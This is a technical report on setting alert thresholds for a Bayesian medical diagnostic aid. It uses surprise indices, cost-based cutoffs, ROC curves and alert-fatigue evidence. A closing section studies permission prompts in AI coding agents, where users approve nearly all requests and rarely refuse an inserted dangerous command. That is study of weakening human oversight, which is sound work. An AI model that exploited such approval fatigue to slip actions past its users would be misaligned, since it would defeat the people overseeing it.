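Some sources of error are common enough to include in the model from the start. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes how the CHILD network for congenital heart disease distinguishes between a baby having an enlarged left ventricle and a report saying so. The network allows for a 5% chance of a false positive report and a 10% chance of a false negative, so it covers a misread electrocardiogram. However, it also assumes that a baby has one of six diseases, so it doesn't cover a baby with any other disease.

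A newer method, *node-splitting*, estimates the same quantity from two separate sources of information and checks whether the estimates agree. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* applies it to any variable in a network, but each split requires a new run of the model. In *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) point out that node-splitting can locate a conflict without describing it well, and they combine it with statistics designed to detect particular kinds of error.

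### Testing the model over many patients

An aid that has seen many patients can also test whether its model fits them as a group. In *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning*, Laskey (1992) criticizes her earlier straw-model method for giving no guidance on how to choose the straw model. Her new test does not need a rival model.

The test uses the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a patient's findings. A model also predicts what its average score over many patients should be. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for the $k$th combination of findings, the predicted average is

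$$\mu_p = \sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

This is minus the model's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its outcomes are. For the original aid, $\mu_p$ is −2.27. If $n$ patients have an average score of $\bar{Y}$ and a standard deviation of $S$, the test statistic is

$$W = \frac{\bar{Y} - \mu_p}{S/\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the model is right and there are enough patients, $W$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

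Rare failures take a long time to show up in this average. Suppose 5% of patients are uncovered and all eight combinations of findings are equally common among them. On average, $W$ would reach −1.96 after about 500 patients. If only 1% were uncovered, it would take about 9,100. The test therefore can't replace alerts about individual patients.

Laskey also points out that the overall test can't detect a wrong structure if the model's probabilities were fitted to the data. Suppose a version of the aid omits the diseases and treats the three findings as unrelated, with each finding's frequency taken from the hospital's records. This model predicts an average score of −2.65. The patients in those records also average −2.65, because the average depends only on how common each finding is. $W$ is therefore zero, even though the model contains no information that would help with a diagnosis.

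To find missing links, Laskey repeats the test for each value of each variable, using only the patients who have that value. Among patients with finding 1, the useless model predicts an average score of −1.65 for the other two findings. If the original aid describes these patients correctly, their actual average is −1.21. The other findings are more predictable than the useless model implies because it omits their connection with finding 1. With 100 such patients, $W$ would be about 6.8. A result like this suggests adding a link between finding 1 and some other variable, but doesn't identify which one.

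Testing every variable separately will produce some false alarms. A network of 20 variables with three values each needs 60 tests, and about three will fall outside the 5% limits even if the model is right. *Conflict Diagnostics* recommends methods that control the proportion of false discoveries when someone checks many parts of a model. Laskey still considers the pattern of results a useful guide to where the model may be wrong.

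Incomplete records are another problem, because doctors do not order the same tests for everyone. Laskey replaces the missing part of a score with its expected value. But when patients are missing different results, she has no theory for the distribution of $W$, so it is only a rough indicator.

In *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2000), Williamson, Almond and Mislevy tested similar measures on 1,000 simulated doctors. Their network inferred each doctor's abilities from how five patients responded to treatment. When the researchers removed one ability from the model, two of the measures detected a problem overall when applied to 100 doctors, but not to 50. Neither detected a moderate error in the model's probabilities overall, even with all 1,000 doctors.

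The same two measures identified patient 5, whose treatment depended strongly on the missing ability. With 500 or more doctors, one of the measures also flagged patient 1, whose part of the model was correct. Williamson and colleagues call this "collateral significance". An error in one part of the network distorts predictions elsewhere, so the part with poor predictions is not always the part to repair. Williamson and colleagues rejected the ordinary log score because it gave too many false positives. They later reanalysed two models with a correction for multiple testing, which nearly eliminated false positives in both. The evidence comes from one small, invented network, but it is a good reason to calibrate a test by simulation before relying on the normal approximation.

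Other researchers score each case using a model fitted only to earlier cases. Yang and colleagues note that testing a model on the same data used to fit it can make a check too lenient, and this method avoids that. The problem with the overall score remains, because a model with a missing link can still predict its own average score correctly.

Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, used this method on a study of childhood illness in New Zealand. The statistic for stressful family events was 2.95, while those for the other three variables were within the usual limits. By examining families in different circumstances separately, they traced the poor fit to those with both low social and low economic status. They addressed this with a model that lets the relationships between variables differ from group to group.

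### Whom to alert

Kim and Valtorta stress that a conflict in one case does not show that the model is bad, because its assumptions may not suit that case. If one patient has a high index but other patients' scores are normal, the aid should tell the treating doctor that "this case looks unusual". Before doing so, it should check for a rare explanation if the check takes little computation.

The message "This model needs revision" is for the people who maintain the aid, and is appropriate when the scores are consistently worse than the model predicts or when similar conflicts keep occurring. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) gives an example using records of 392 women. The model predicted diabetes poorly for women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index. The five records with the most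 influence on the model were all of women with low glucose who tested positive for diabetes. Any one of these women might be an unusual patient, but together they suggest that the model is missing something about diabetes in women with low glucose.

A model can also need revision when no individual patient looks unusual. Suppose the hospital's patients change, so that 40% have A and 40% have B, instead of 50% and 30%. The findings of each patient with B still look typical, but the aid gives B too low a probability. On average, the overall test would take about 1,700 patients to detect the change. Interrupting the doctor about each of them would make little sense when the maintainers could correct two numbers. (Tests for shift in learned models look for similar changes.)

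Sometimes the aid should alert both the maintainers and the doctor. The aid's model predicts that two patients in 1,000 will have all three findings. If the hospital sees eight in 1,000, the model is probably wrong, because it gives eight or more only about a one in 900 chance. If the six extra patients are all uncovered, $\varepsilon^*$ for this combination is about 0.75, not 0.139. The maintainers should investigate, but repairing the model may take months. Until then, an alert about each new patient with these findings is worth about 36, so the aid should alert the doctor too.

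## Setting the alert threshold from the costs

Assigning a cost to an alert lets us decide how high the surprise index must be before the aid interrupts the doctor. It also answers questions that two papers leave open. Laskey has the system start revising its model when the likelihood ratio becomes "unacceptably large", but doesn't say what would make it unacceptable. Jensen and colleagues end their paper by saying that the significance of specific positive conflict values still needs work.

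### A cutoff for the index

The formula below, which is new to this report, combines Laskey's posterior odds with the alert rule. It assumes for now that the straw model gives the true distribution of findings in uncovered patients.

Written as odds, the rule is to alert when

$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} > \frac{c/h + D}{L - c/h}.$$

If the straw model is right, the odds on the left are the prior odds of failure multiplied by $2^{c_S}$. Solving for $c_S$ gives the cutoff, above which the aid should alert:

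$$K^* = \log_2\left[\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \times \frac{c/h + D}{L - c/h}\right].$$

With the figures from the running example, the quantity in brackets is 99 × 4/98 = 4.04, so $K^*$ is about 2.0 bits (each bit doubles the ratio). The aid should alert the doctor when the findings are more than about four times as probable under the straw model as under its own model.

With independence as the straw model, three combinations in the toy example pass this test: all three findings together, and finding 2 with either of the others. A patient with none of the findings has an index of 1.29 and should not trigger an alert.

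The next table gives $K^*$ for other values of $\varepsilon$ and $L$, with $c = 1$, $h = 0.5$ and $D = 2$ as before.

| Avoidable loss $L$ | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | never alert | never alert | never alert |
| 3 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | −1.3 | −4.8 |

In the top row, $L$ is at most $c/h = 2$, so no alert is worthwhile. As $L$ falls towards 2, $K^*$ rises without limit.

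When $K^*$ is negative, the aid should send an alert by default. With $L = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it should stay silent only if the findings are at least 2.5 times as probable under its own model as under the straw model.

Kim and Valtorta alert the user whenever the index is positive, which is equivalent to setting $K^*$ at zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the running values of $c$, $h$ and $D$, that threshold would be right if $L$ were 398. Their paper doesn't discuss costs, so they presumably didn't base the threshold on them.

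### How much false alerts can cost

Laskey's Theorem 1 limits how often covered patients can exceed any cutoff. With $K^* = 2.01$, the limit is 1/4.04, or 24.8%. If 100 of 10,000 patients are uncovered, the other 9,900 can produce at most about 2,450 false alerts. The average loss per false alert is $c + hD = 2$, so the total loss is at most about 4,900.

An alert about an uncovered patient gains $hL - c = 49$ on average. If the aid detected all 100 of these patients, the total gain would also be 4,900. The two totals are equal for any inputs because $2^{K^*}$ is the ratio of $(1-\varepsilon)(c + hD)$ to $\varepsilon(hL - c)$.

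The policy could still result in a net loss, because the calculation compares the worst possible loss from false alerts with the gain from *perfect* detection, and the straw model may miss failures.

In the toy example, the three combinations above the cutoff produce about 217 false alerts, for a total loss of 434. The policy needs to detect at least nine of the 100 uncovered patients to produce a net gain. If those patients' findings are independent, it detects about 16 and gains about 340 overall. If all 100 patients have finding 1 alone, it detects none and loses 434.

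A hospital that distrusts its straw model can partly protect itself by raising the cutoff. For any cutoff $K$ above $K^*$, the policy is sure to gain if it detects more than a fraction $2^{K^*-K}$ of uncovered patients. At $K = 4$ that fraction is 25%, and each additional bit of cutoff halves it. But a higher cutoff also misses more failures.

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) uses *e-values*, which are values of a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. The ratio $P^s(e)/P^a(e)$ is such a statistic for covered patients, so Laskey's limit follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often it can be large.

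Grünwald limits the expected loss as well as the error rate. Suppose the hospital will accept an average loss of $\ell$ per covered patient from needless interventions. It may then take an action only if the loss from taking it needlessly is at most $\ell$ times the e-value. With $\ell = 0.5$, the aid could send an alert (a loss of 2 if needless) when the e-value reaches 4, and hand the case to the specialist (a loss of 12 if needless) when it reaches 24. The average loss on covered patients stays within 0.5 however many such options there are, and even if someone sets the losses after seeing the findings. This is useful on a ward where the loss from an interruption changes by the hour.

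The same guarantee fails for *p-values*. A p-value is the probability, if the model holds, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Habbema's total probability of surprising findings is a p-value. In Grünwald's example, needlessly taking one of three increasingly drastic actions causes a loss of 20, 100 or 500 times the accepted average. Choosing among them by p-value produces an average loss 2.6 times the accepted one. With more actions, the average loss can grow without limit.

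This is a good reason to prefer the surprise index when the aid has several ways to respond. But like Theorem 1, it limits only the losses on patients the model covers.

### Using past failures instead

A hospital with records of past failures does not need to assume that the straw model is right. It can calculate the index for each old case and, for a range of cutoffs, plot the share of uncovered patients detected against the share of covered patients who trigger false alerts. This plot is called a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve and comes from signal detection theory.

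Let $t$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-alert rate. The average gain per patient is

$$\varepsilon\,t\,(hL - c) - (1-\varepsilon)\,f\,(c + hD).$$

Lowering the cutoff slightly raises both rates. It is worth doing as long as the extra detections outweigh the extra false alerts, which means as long as the slope of the curve is greater than

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(c + hD)}{\varepsilon(hL - c)}.$$

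The best cutoff is where the slope falls to this value. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) give a general version of this condition in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954).

In the running example, the required slope is 99 × 2/49 = 4.04, as before. The slope at a cutoff is how many times more common that score is among uncovered patients than among covered ones. If the straw model were exactly right, the slope at an index of $K$ would be $2^K$, and the best cutoff would be $K^*$. With real failures, the slope may reach 4.04 at a different cutoff.

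The table shows how this could happen. The false alerts follow from the toy model, but the detections are invented. Half the uncovered patients have none of the three findings. Each slope is the rise in the detection rate from the row above divided by the rise in the false-alert rate.

| Alert if $c_J$ is above | Detected, of 100 | False alerts, of 9,900 | Slope | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
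| 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 | 107 |
| 2.5 | 11 | 154 | 5.9 | 231 |
| 2 | 14 | 217 | 4.7 | 252 |
| 1 | 64 | 1,367 | 4.3 | 402 |
| 0 | 70 | 2,304 | 0.6 | −1,178 |
| no cutoff | 100 | 9,900 | 0.4 | −14,900 |

The slope is still above 4.04 when the cutoff drops from 2 to 1, so the hospital should choose 1. The independence model had understated how often uncovered patients have no findings. Lowering the cutoff to 0 would be a mistake because it would add 937 false alerts and only six detections.

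The choice between cutoffs of 2 and 1 is close. Of the 100 uncovered patients, 50 had no findings. If only 46 had had none, lowering the cutoff would have produced a net loss. A difference of four patients could easily be due to chance. Most hospitals will have far fewer than 100 known failures, so they can use the curve to rule out bad cutoffs but not to find the best one exactly.

The records can also be biased. Swets and colleagues warn that the system under test should not influence which cases count as positive. If doctors discover disease D mainly in patients they investigated after an alert, the records will contain too few of the failures the aid missed, and its detection rate will look too high. The method of confirming a diagnosis can cause a similar problem, because cases that reach a pathologist tend to be clearer and are probably easier for the aid too.

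Even two points on a curve can help in choosing a threshold. For breast cancer screening, Swets and colleagues imagine a strict threshold that detects 80% of cancers with a 20% false-positive rate, and a lenient one that detects 95% with a 50% rate. The slope between them is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If one woman in 100 has cancer, the lenient threshold is better only if the benefit of detecting a cancer is more than 198 times the harm of a false positive. People may find it easier to judge whether that is true than to say what the best threshold is.

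### What a fixed error rate implies

Many researchers skip these calculations and fix the false-positive rate, usually at 5%. Swets and colleagues list a fixed rate as one possible goal when a higher rate would be intolerable. The aid could do the same and allow alerts on 5% of covered patients.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, work out what that convention implies when scores in the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread. They use $d'$, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, to measure how well a test separates the groups. At a 5% false-positive rate, the slope of the ROC curve is 3.63 when $d'$ is 2, and 1.36 when $d'$ is 0.2.

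For an aid that fails on 1% of patients, a slope of 3.63 is right if a correct alert gains 27 times what a false one loses, and a slope of 1.36 is right if it gains 73 times as much. A hospital that replaced a poor score with a good one, but kept the 5% false-alert rate, would be acting as though failures had become much less serious, because the implied ratio would fall from 73 to 27 without anyone having chosen either value.

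The next table gives the consequences for 10,000 patients, calculated from the same distributions and the running costs.

| Separation $d'$ | Failure probability $\varepsilon$ | Best false-alert rate | Gain at the best rate | Gain at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.5% | 2,145 | 2,140 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.9% | 333 | 282 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | −626 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 53 | −686 |

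In the top row, 5% happens to be close to optimal. It is a poor choice for a weak score, which should hardly ever trigger an alert, and for a good score when failures are rare.

A hospital could instead use Theorem 1 to *guarantee* a rate of at most 5% by setting the cutoff at 4.3 bits. In the toy example, no combination of findings has a $c_J$ that high, so the aid would never send an alert. The formula for $K^*$ gives a cutoff of 4.3 bits when the avoidable loss is about 22, not 100.

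Kaivanto and Steel argue that whether the 5% convention is too strict depends on the base rate (the share of tested hypotheses that are true) as well as on how much worse a missed effect is than a false alarm. Critics who call the convention too strict sometimes consider only the second factor. Suppose $d' = 2$ and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The 5% level is still too lenient if false hypotheses outnumber true ones by more than about 36 to 1. The same reasoning applies to alerts, since covered patients outnumber uncovered ones by 99 to 1 in the patient example.

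One alternative is to choose the error rate that minimizes the expected total cost of both kinds of error. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) sets out the calculation, which still needs a cost ratio. Minimizing the total number of errors implicitly sets this ratio to 1. For the aid, that would mean treating a missed failure as no worse than a needless alert, and would put the cutoff at 6.6 bits.

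### The inputs that matter most

Starting from the running figures, doubling $\varepsilon$ or $L$ lowers $K^*$ by about one bit, while doubling $c$ or $D$ raises it by about 0.6. (Halving $h$ has the same effect as doubling $c$, because the formula contains only their ratio.)

The uncertainty in each input matters more than these differences. An expert's estimate of 0.001 for $\varepsilon$ puts the cutoff at 5.4 bits, and an estimate of 0.019 from the records puts it at 1.1 bits. The hospital estimated $L$ at 100 with its one disastrous case and 26 without it, so leaving that case out raises the cutoff from 2.0 to 4.0 bits. A hospital can probably judge the burden of an interruption to within a factor of two, so it should put its effort into counting failures and finding out how bad they were.

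Medical screening shows how much changing the base rate alone can move the best threshold. In an example from the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, early detection of a disease adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away a twentieth of a year. If 10% of people have the disease, the required slope is 0.9, and at the best threshold the test detects 80% of cases with a false-positive rate of 17%. If 1% have it, the required slope is 9.9, and the test detects 42% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1%.

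Kaivanto and Steel find an even larger effect for tuberculosis. They keep the cost ratio at 1/400 and assume a test with $d' = 1$. The best false-positive rate is 1.6% at the prevalence they give for the United States (0.05%) and 78% at the prevalence they give for Lusaka province in Zambia (0.87%). They conclude that base rates have a stronger effect than error costs, partly because a change in prevalence alters both the numerator and the denominator of the odds. For rare failures, altering both adds almost nothing to the effect. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.02 divides the odds by 2.02, while doubling the gain from a correct alert divides the required slope by 2. Base rates matter so much mainly because they can differ between places by a factor of ten or more.

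Each cost term should be the extra cost of an error over the correct decision. In Kaivanto and Steel's figures for lead poisoning, a missed case costs $6,159 and a detected one costs $4,361, so detection saves $1,798. A false positive costs $105 more than a true negative. With a prevalence of 12%, the required slope is 0.43. Entering the full costs of the two errors, $6,159 and $168, would give 0.20 and set the cutoff about one bit too low. Overstating $L$ in the same way would also set the cutoff too low.

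Using one cutoff for a whole hospital is also risky because base rates differ between clinics. Suppose the aid fails for 5% of patients in the travel clinic, because many of them have diseases its model doesn't include. With $L = 100$, the right cutoff there is −0.4, so the aid should alert the doctor unless the findings fit its own model somewhat better than the straw model. If the clinic keeps the general cutoff of 2.0, it is in effect setting $L$ to about 21 instead of 100 for each patient the model doesn't cover. Kaivanto and Steel make this criticism of tuberculosis tests in prisons, where the disease can be 15 or more times as common as outside. They argue that applying the general population's threshold there can amount to placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

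## The cost of interrupting people and how they respond

So far the interruption cost $c$ has been 1 and the probability $h$ that the doctor heeds an alert has been 0.5 for nearly every alert. In practice, $c$ depends on what she is doing when the alert appears, and $h$ depends on the alerts she has already seen.

### Measuring the cost of an interruption

An alert disrupts people for longer than it takes to read. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) describes a short *interruption lag* between noticing an interruption and turning to it, and a *resumption lag* afterwards, while the person recalls where they were. Researchers usually compare people's speed and errors on their main task with and without interruptions. Most studies find that interruptions make people slower and less accurate, although Speier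 and colleagues found this only when the interrupting task was complex enough.

Adamczyk and Bailey found that interruptions cause more stress and frustration between closely related steps of a task than after someone has finished a step. An alert is therefore likely to bother a doctor more while she is working out a dose than just after she has signed a prescription.

Bailey and Konstan found that people do a task faster when it interrupts another task than when they do it by itself, probably because they want to get back to what they were doing. If the same is true of alerts, a hospital that measures only the time doctors spend on each alert will underestimate $c$. Doctors may also be faster partly because they read alerts carelessly, which would lower $h$.

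A visual alert can also hide information. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, count this *obstruction* as part of the cost of an alert. A box that covers the middle of the screen until the user closes it obstructs more than one that appears and disappears by itself. The box might cover the test results a doctor needs to judge the alert.

To use these measurements in the alert rule, the hospital has to convert them to one unit, such as minutes of the doctor's time. Suppose she takes 20 seconds to read the alert and 25 seconds to pick up her earlier task, for a total of 0.75 minutes. Suppose the interruption also adds a 1 in 400 chance of a mistake as bad as losing 100 minutes. That adds 0.25 minutes, so $c$ is 1. Reading the alert accounts for a third of $c$ in this example.

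### Alerting now or later

A computer usually doesn't know what its user is doing, so Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel average the cost over the possibilities. Let $F_j$ be a state of attention, such as "in a meeting" or "browsing documents", and let $C(A, F_j)$ be the cost of an alert of type $A$ in that state. If $E$ is the evidence about what the user is doing, the expected cost of alerting is

$$\mathrm{ECA} = \sum_j C(A, F_j)\,p(F_j \mid E).$$

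The evidence can include her calendar, the time of day, her typing and the sound in the room. This average replaces $c$ in the alert rule.

To decide whether to alert a user about a message, the system compares the expected cost of alerting her with the cost of delay. Each message loses value at some rate per minute, which the system estimates by averaging over how urgent the message might be. Since the user will eventually look at her messages without prompting, the benefit of an alert is only the loss it prevents by getting her to look sooner. The system should send the alert if that benefit is greater than the expected cost of alerting her.

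For the patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.139, an alert is worth 6.1 before subtracting the interruption cost. Suppose the patient will get the drug for A in an hour, and the alert's value falls steadily to zero over that hour, by about 0.1 a minute. Suppose also that without an alert, the doctor won't open the record again until it is too late.

There is an 80% chance that she is now with another patient, when an interruption costs 5, and a 20% chance that she is at her desk, when it costs 1. The expected cost of alerting her now is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. In ten minutes, there will be only a 10% chance that she is still with that patient, so the expected cost will fall to 1.4.

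| Option | Value of the warning | Expected cost of alerting | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 6.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Wait ten minutes, then alert | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best option. But if the patient were due to get the drug in 15 minutes, a 10-minute wait would lose two thirds of the warning's value and leave a net value of 0.6, so the aid should alert the doctor at once.

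A system can also wait without knowing exactly when the user will be free. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues) describes *bounded deferral*, in which a device waits for a good moment to interrupt but always delivers the message before a deadline.

The deadline for an alert should depend on how long the user can still act on it. *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetrys* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person walking through a kitchen who doesn't know that oil has spilled in front of one of the two ovens. The assistant becomes fairly sure that she is heading for the oil only after she has gone through a one-way door. A warning then would prevent a fall but leave her unable to reach the other oven, so the assistant should warn her before she goes through the door, while it is still unsure.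 Similarly, the aid shouldn't wait for proof that the patient has D if the doctor is about to give a drug whose effects she can't reverse.

Warning people too early can also cause false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an early warning to a driver leaves more time for the danger to disappear.

Some alerts that are not worth sending separately are worth combining into one message. Suppose three patients each have an $\varepsilon^*$ of 0.035, just below the threshold. An alert about each is worth about 0.8, less than the interruption cost of 1, so the aid should not send any of them alone. Together they are worth about 2.4, so a single message that costs 1.5 has a net value of about 0.9. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values can overstate the benefit when the messages concern the same thing. For example, if one faulty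 machine caused all three conflicts, the doctor needs to hear about it only once.

The evidence for these methods is mostly about estimating urgency. One of the three researchers rated 200 of his email messages, and his ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's. This suggests that software can learn one person's priorities, but the comparison didn't test whether better timing helps people work.

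### How false alerts change the response

Researchers distinguish two ways of responding to a warning system. *Compliance*, which $h$ measures, means acting when a warning appears. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines *reliance* as taking the absence of a warning to mean that all is well.

False alarms usually reduce compliance. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. At the third warning, drivers whose first two warnings had been true moved over faster than those who had already had a false alarm. It made no difference whether drivers had had one false alarm or two.

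The effect of false alarms varies a lot between experiments. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested sound cues for road hazards. When the researchers added false alarms, participants ignored the cues whether the system was mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which compliance depended on reliability, and with others in which compliance barely changed as false alarms increased. One study found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

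These experiments support the idea that $h$ can fall, but a hospital can't use them to set its value. Laboratory alarms are also often much more accurate than the aid's alerts would be. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants used an automated detector to look for mines, which were present in half the trials. Even in the condition with more false alarms, the detector gave 45 correct alarms and 12 false ones. With the cutoff calculated from the costs, the diagnostic aid would send about 16 correct alerts and 217 false ones.

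Designers of many real alarm systems set the threshold very low so that the systems miss as little as possible, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

Relying on alerts can cause losses that the alert rule doesn't count. The aid sends no alert about the other 84 uncovered patients. If the doctor comes to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the model applies, she may question its advice less often than before the hospital introduced alerts. The policy had an estimated net gain of 340 over 10,000 patients. If it led her to miss four failures that she would otherwise have noticed, at an average loss of 100 each, the added loss of 400 would exceed that gain.

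### Overridden alerts in clinical software

Hospitals have for years used software that warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. These warnings show how doctors respond to frequent interruptions, but they are not tests of alerts about a model's limits, because they usually concern risks that the software does represent.

Prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts, meaning they dismiss the warning and go ahead, according to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that overriding can become a habit that causes clinicians to miss true warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, whose systematic review includes 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, say poor acceptance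 is often linked to *alert fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alerts.

Rates vary widely even within one hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a retrospective study, reports that the system intercepted 96.9% of 3,427 prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54.2% of 68,341 with warnings, and 1.0% of 52,146 with reminders. The three alert levels also covered different kinds of error, so we can't attribute the whole difference to how forcefully the system interrupted. Still, using a single value of $h$ for all three would clearly be a mistake.

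Responses can also depend on the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% overall. The counts imply that they accepted 96% of alerts about patients who had not taken such a drug before, but only 40% of alerts about patients who had. Some clinicians may reasonably have expected a patient who had tolerated the drug before to tolerate it again, while others may have been renewing a prescription out of habit. The yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, so alerts don't always lose their effect over time.

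An override can therefore be a good decision. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of one system's alerts were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report, describes a framework by Allison McCoy and colleagues that separates justifiable overrides from failures to follow good advice. The framework also counts successes and unintended harm, so a hospital using it can't treat every accepted alert as a benefit.

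Doctors may also act on an alert they have overridden. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are only stated intentions, but if the doctors carried them out, the 60% override rate understates the alerts' influence.

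Two hospitals with the same override rate could need very different thresholds. Suppose 7% of alerts are correct. In the first hospital, doctors follow 80% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones. In the second, they follow 10% of both kinds. The override rate is about 90% in both, but with the running costs the threshold for $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.014 in the first and 0.118 in the second. A hospital has to review a sample of overrides and check whether each patient needed different treatment to find out which of the two it resembles.

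### When worthwhile alerts add up to a loss

If $h$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the running example, the threshold rises from 0.039 to 0.118, so an alert about a patient whose $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.05 is no longer worth sending. But $h$ may have fallen because the aid sent too many alerts like that one, each of which seemed worthwhile at the time.

Suppose the aid could alert a doctor about 200 patients, 20 with an $\varepsilon^*$ of 0.3 and 180 with an $\varepsilon^*$ of 0.05. If she heeds half of her alerts, each one has a net value of 13.3 for the first group and 0.55 for the second. Judged one at a time, all 200 alerts are worth sending, for an apparent total net value of 365.

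The calculation assumes that the extra alerts do not affect $h$. On average, 30% of the alerts are correct if the aid alerts the doctor only about the 20 high-risk patients, but only 7.5% are correct if it alerts her about all 200. If she responds to the 200 alerts by heeding one in ten, the total net value is −87, compared with 266 if the aid had alerted her only about the 20 high-risk patients.

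| Policy | Heeding probability | Total net value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest alerts | 0.5 | 266 |
| All 200 alerts, with no effect on heeding | 0.5 | 365 |
| All 200 alerts, with fatigue | 0.1 | −87 |

The extra alerts make the policy worse if they reduce $h$ below 0.41, and the policy as a whole loses if $h$ falls below 0.18.

The rule can include this effect. Let $G$ be the total of $\varepsilon^*L - (1-\varepsilon^*)D$ over the other alerts, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which one more alert lowers $h$. The net value of that alert is then approximately

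$$h\,[\varepsilon^*L - (1-\varepsilon^*)D] - c - \delta G.$$

In the example, $h$ falls by 0.4 over 180 extra alerts, about 0.0022 per alert. For the 20 strongest alerts, $G$ is 572, so even the first extra alert causes a further loss of about 1.27, which lowers its net value from 0.55 to −0.72. Adding 1.27 to $c$ raises the threshold from 0.039 to 0.064, which correctly excludes the weaker alerts.

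A hospital that updates $h$ regularly but ignores $\delta$ could keep switching between sending all its alerts and sending only the strongest. When $h$ is 0.5, the hospital follows the basic rule and sends all 200 alerts, which reduces $h$ to 0.1. It then sends only the 20 strongest. If the doctor's attention recovers, $h$ returns to 0.5 and the hospital starts sending the weaker alerts again.

The steady fall in $h$ is an assumption, and estimating $\delta$ would be difficult. If doctors react as the drivers in the emergency-vehicle experiment did, most of the damage comes from the first few false alerts. Halving the number of weak alerts might then achieve little, and the hospital would need to remove nearly all of them or show them where they don't interrupt the doctor.

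Removing alerts may do little harm if doctors were not using them. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians said that alerts were helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing them without reading them. The researchers removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and found no significant change in prescribing. Even at five seconds each, those alerts had taken about 18 hours of doctors' time a month. A few of the removed alerts may still have been useful, with an effect too small to detect.

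### Approval requests in AI tools

AI coding agents, which write code and run commands for a developer, often ask for permission before they act. An agent that asks about every command is in effect using an alert threshold close to zero. The failures are different from a missing disease, but the requests show how people respond when they have to make the same kind of judgement repeatedly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With these rates as $h$ in the running example, the threshold for $\varepsilon^*$ would rise from 0.077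 to 0.216 over a session.

The decline is large, but there are reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who clicked quickly may also have seen more requests, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers. Anthropic also used the study to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check it had developed.

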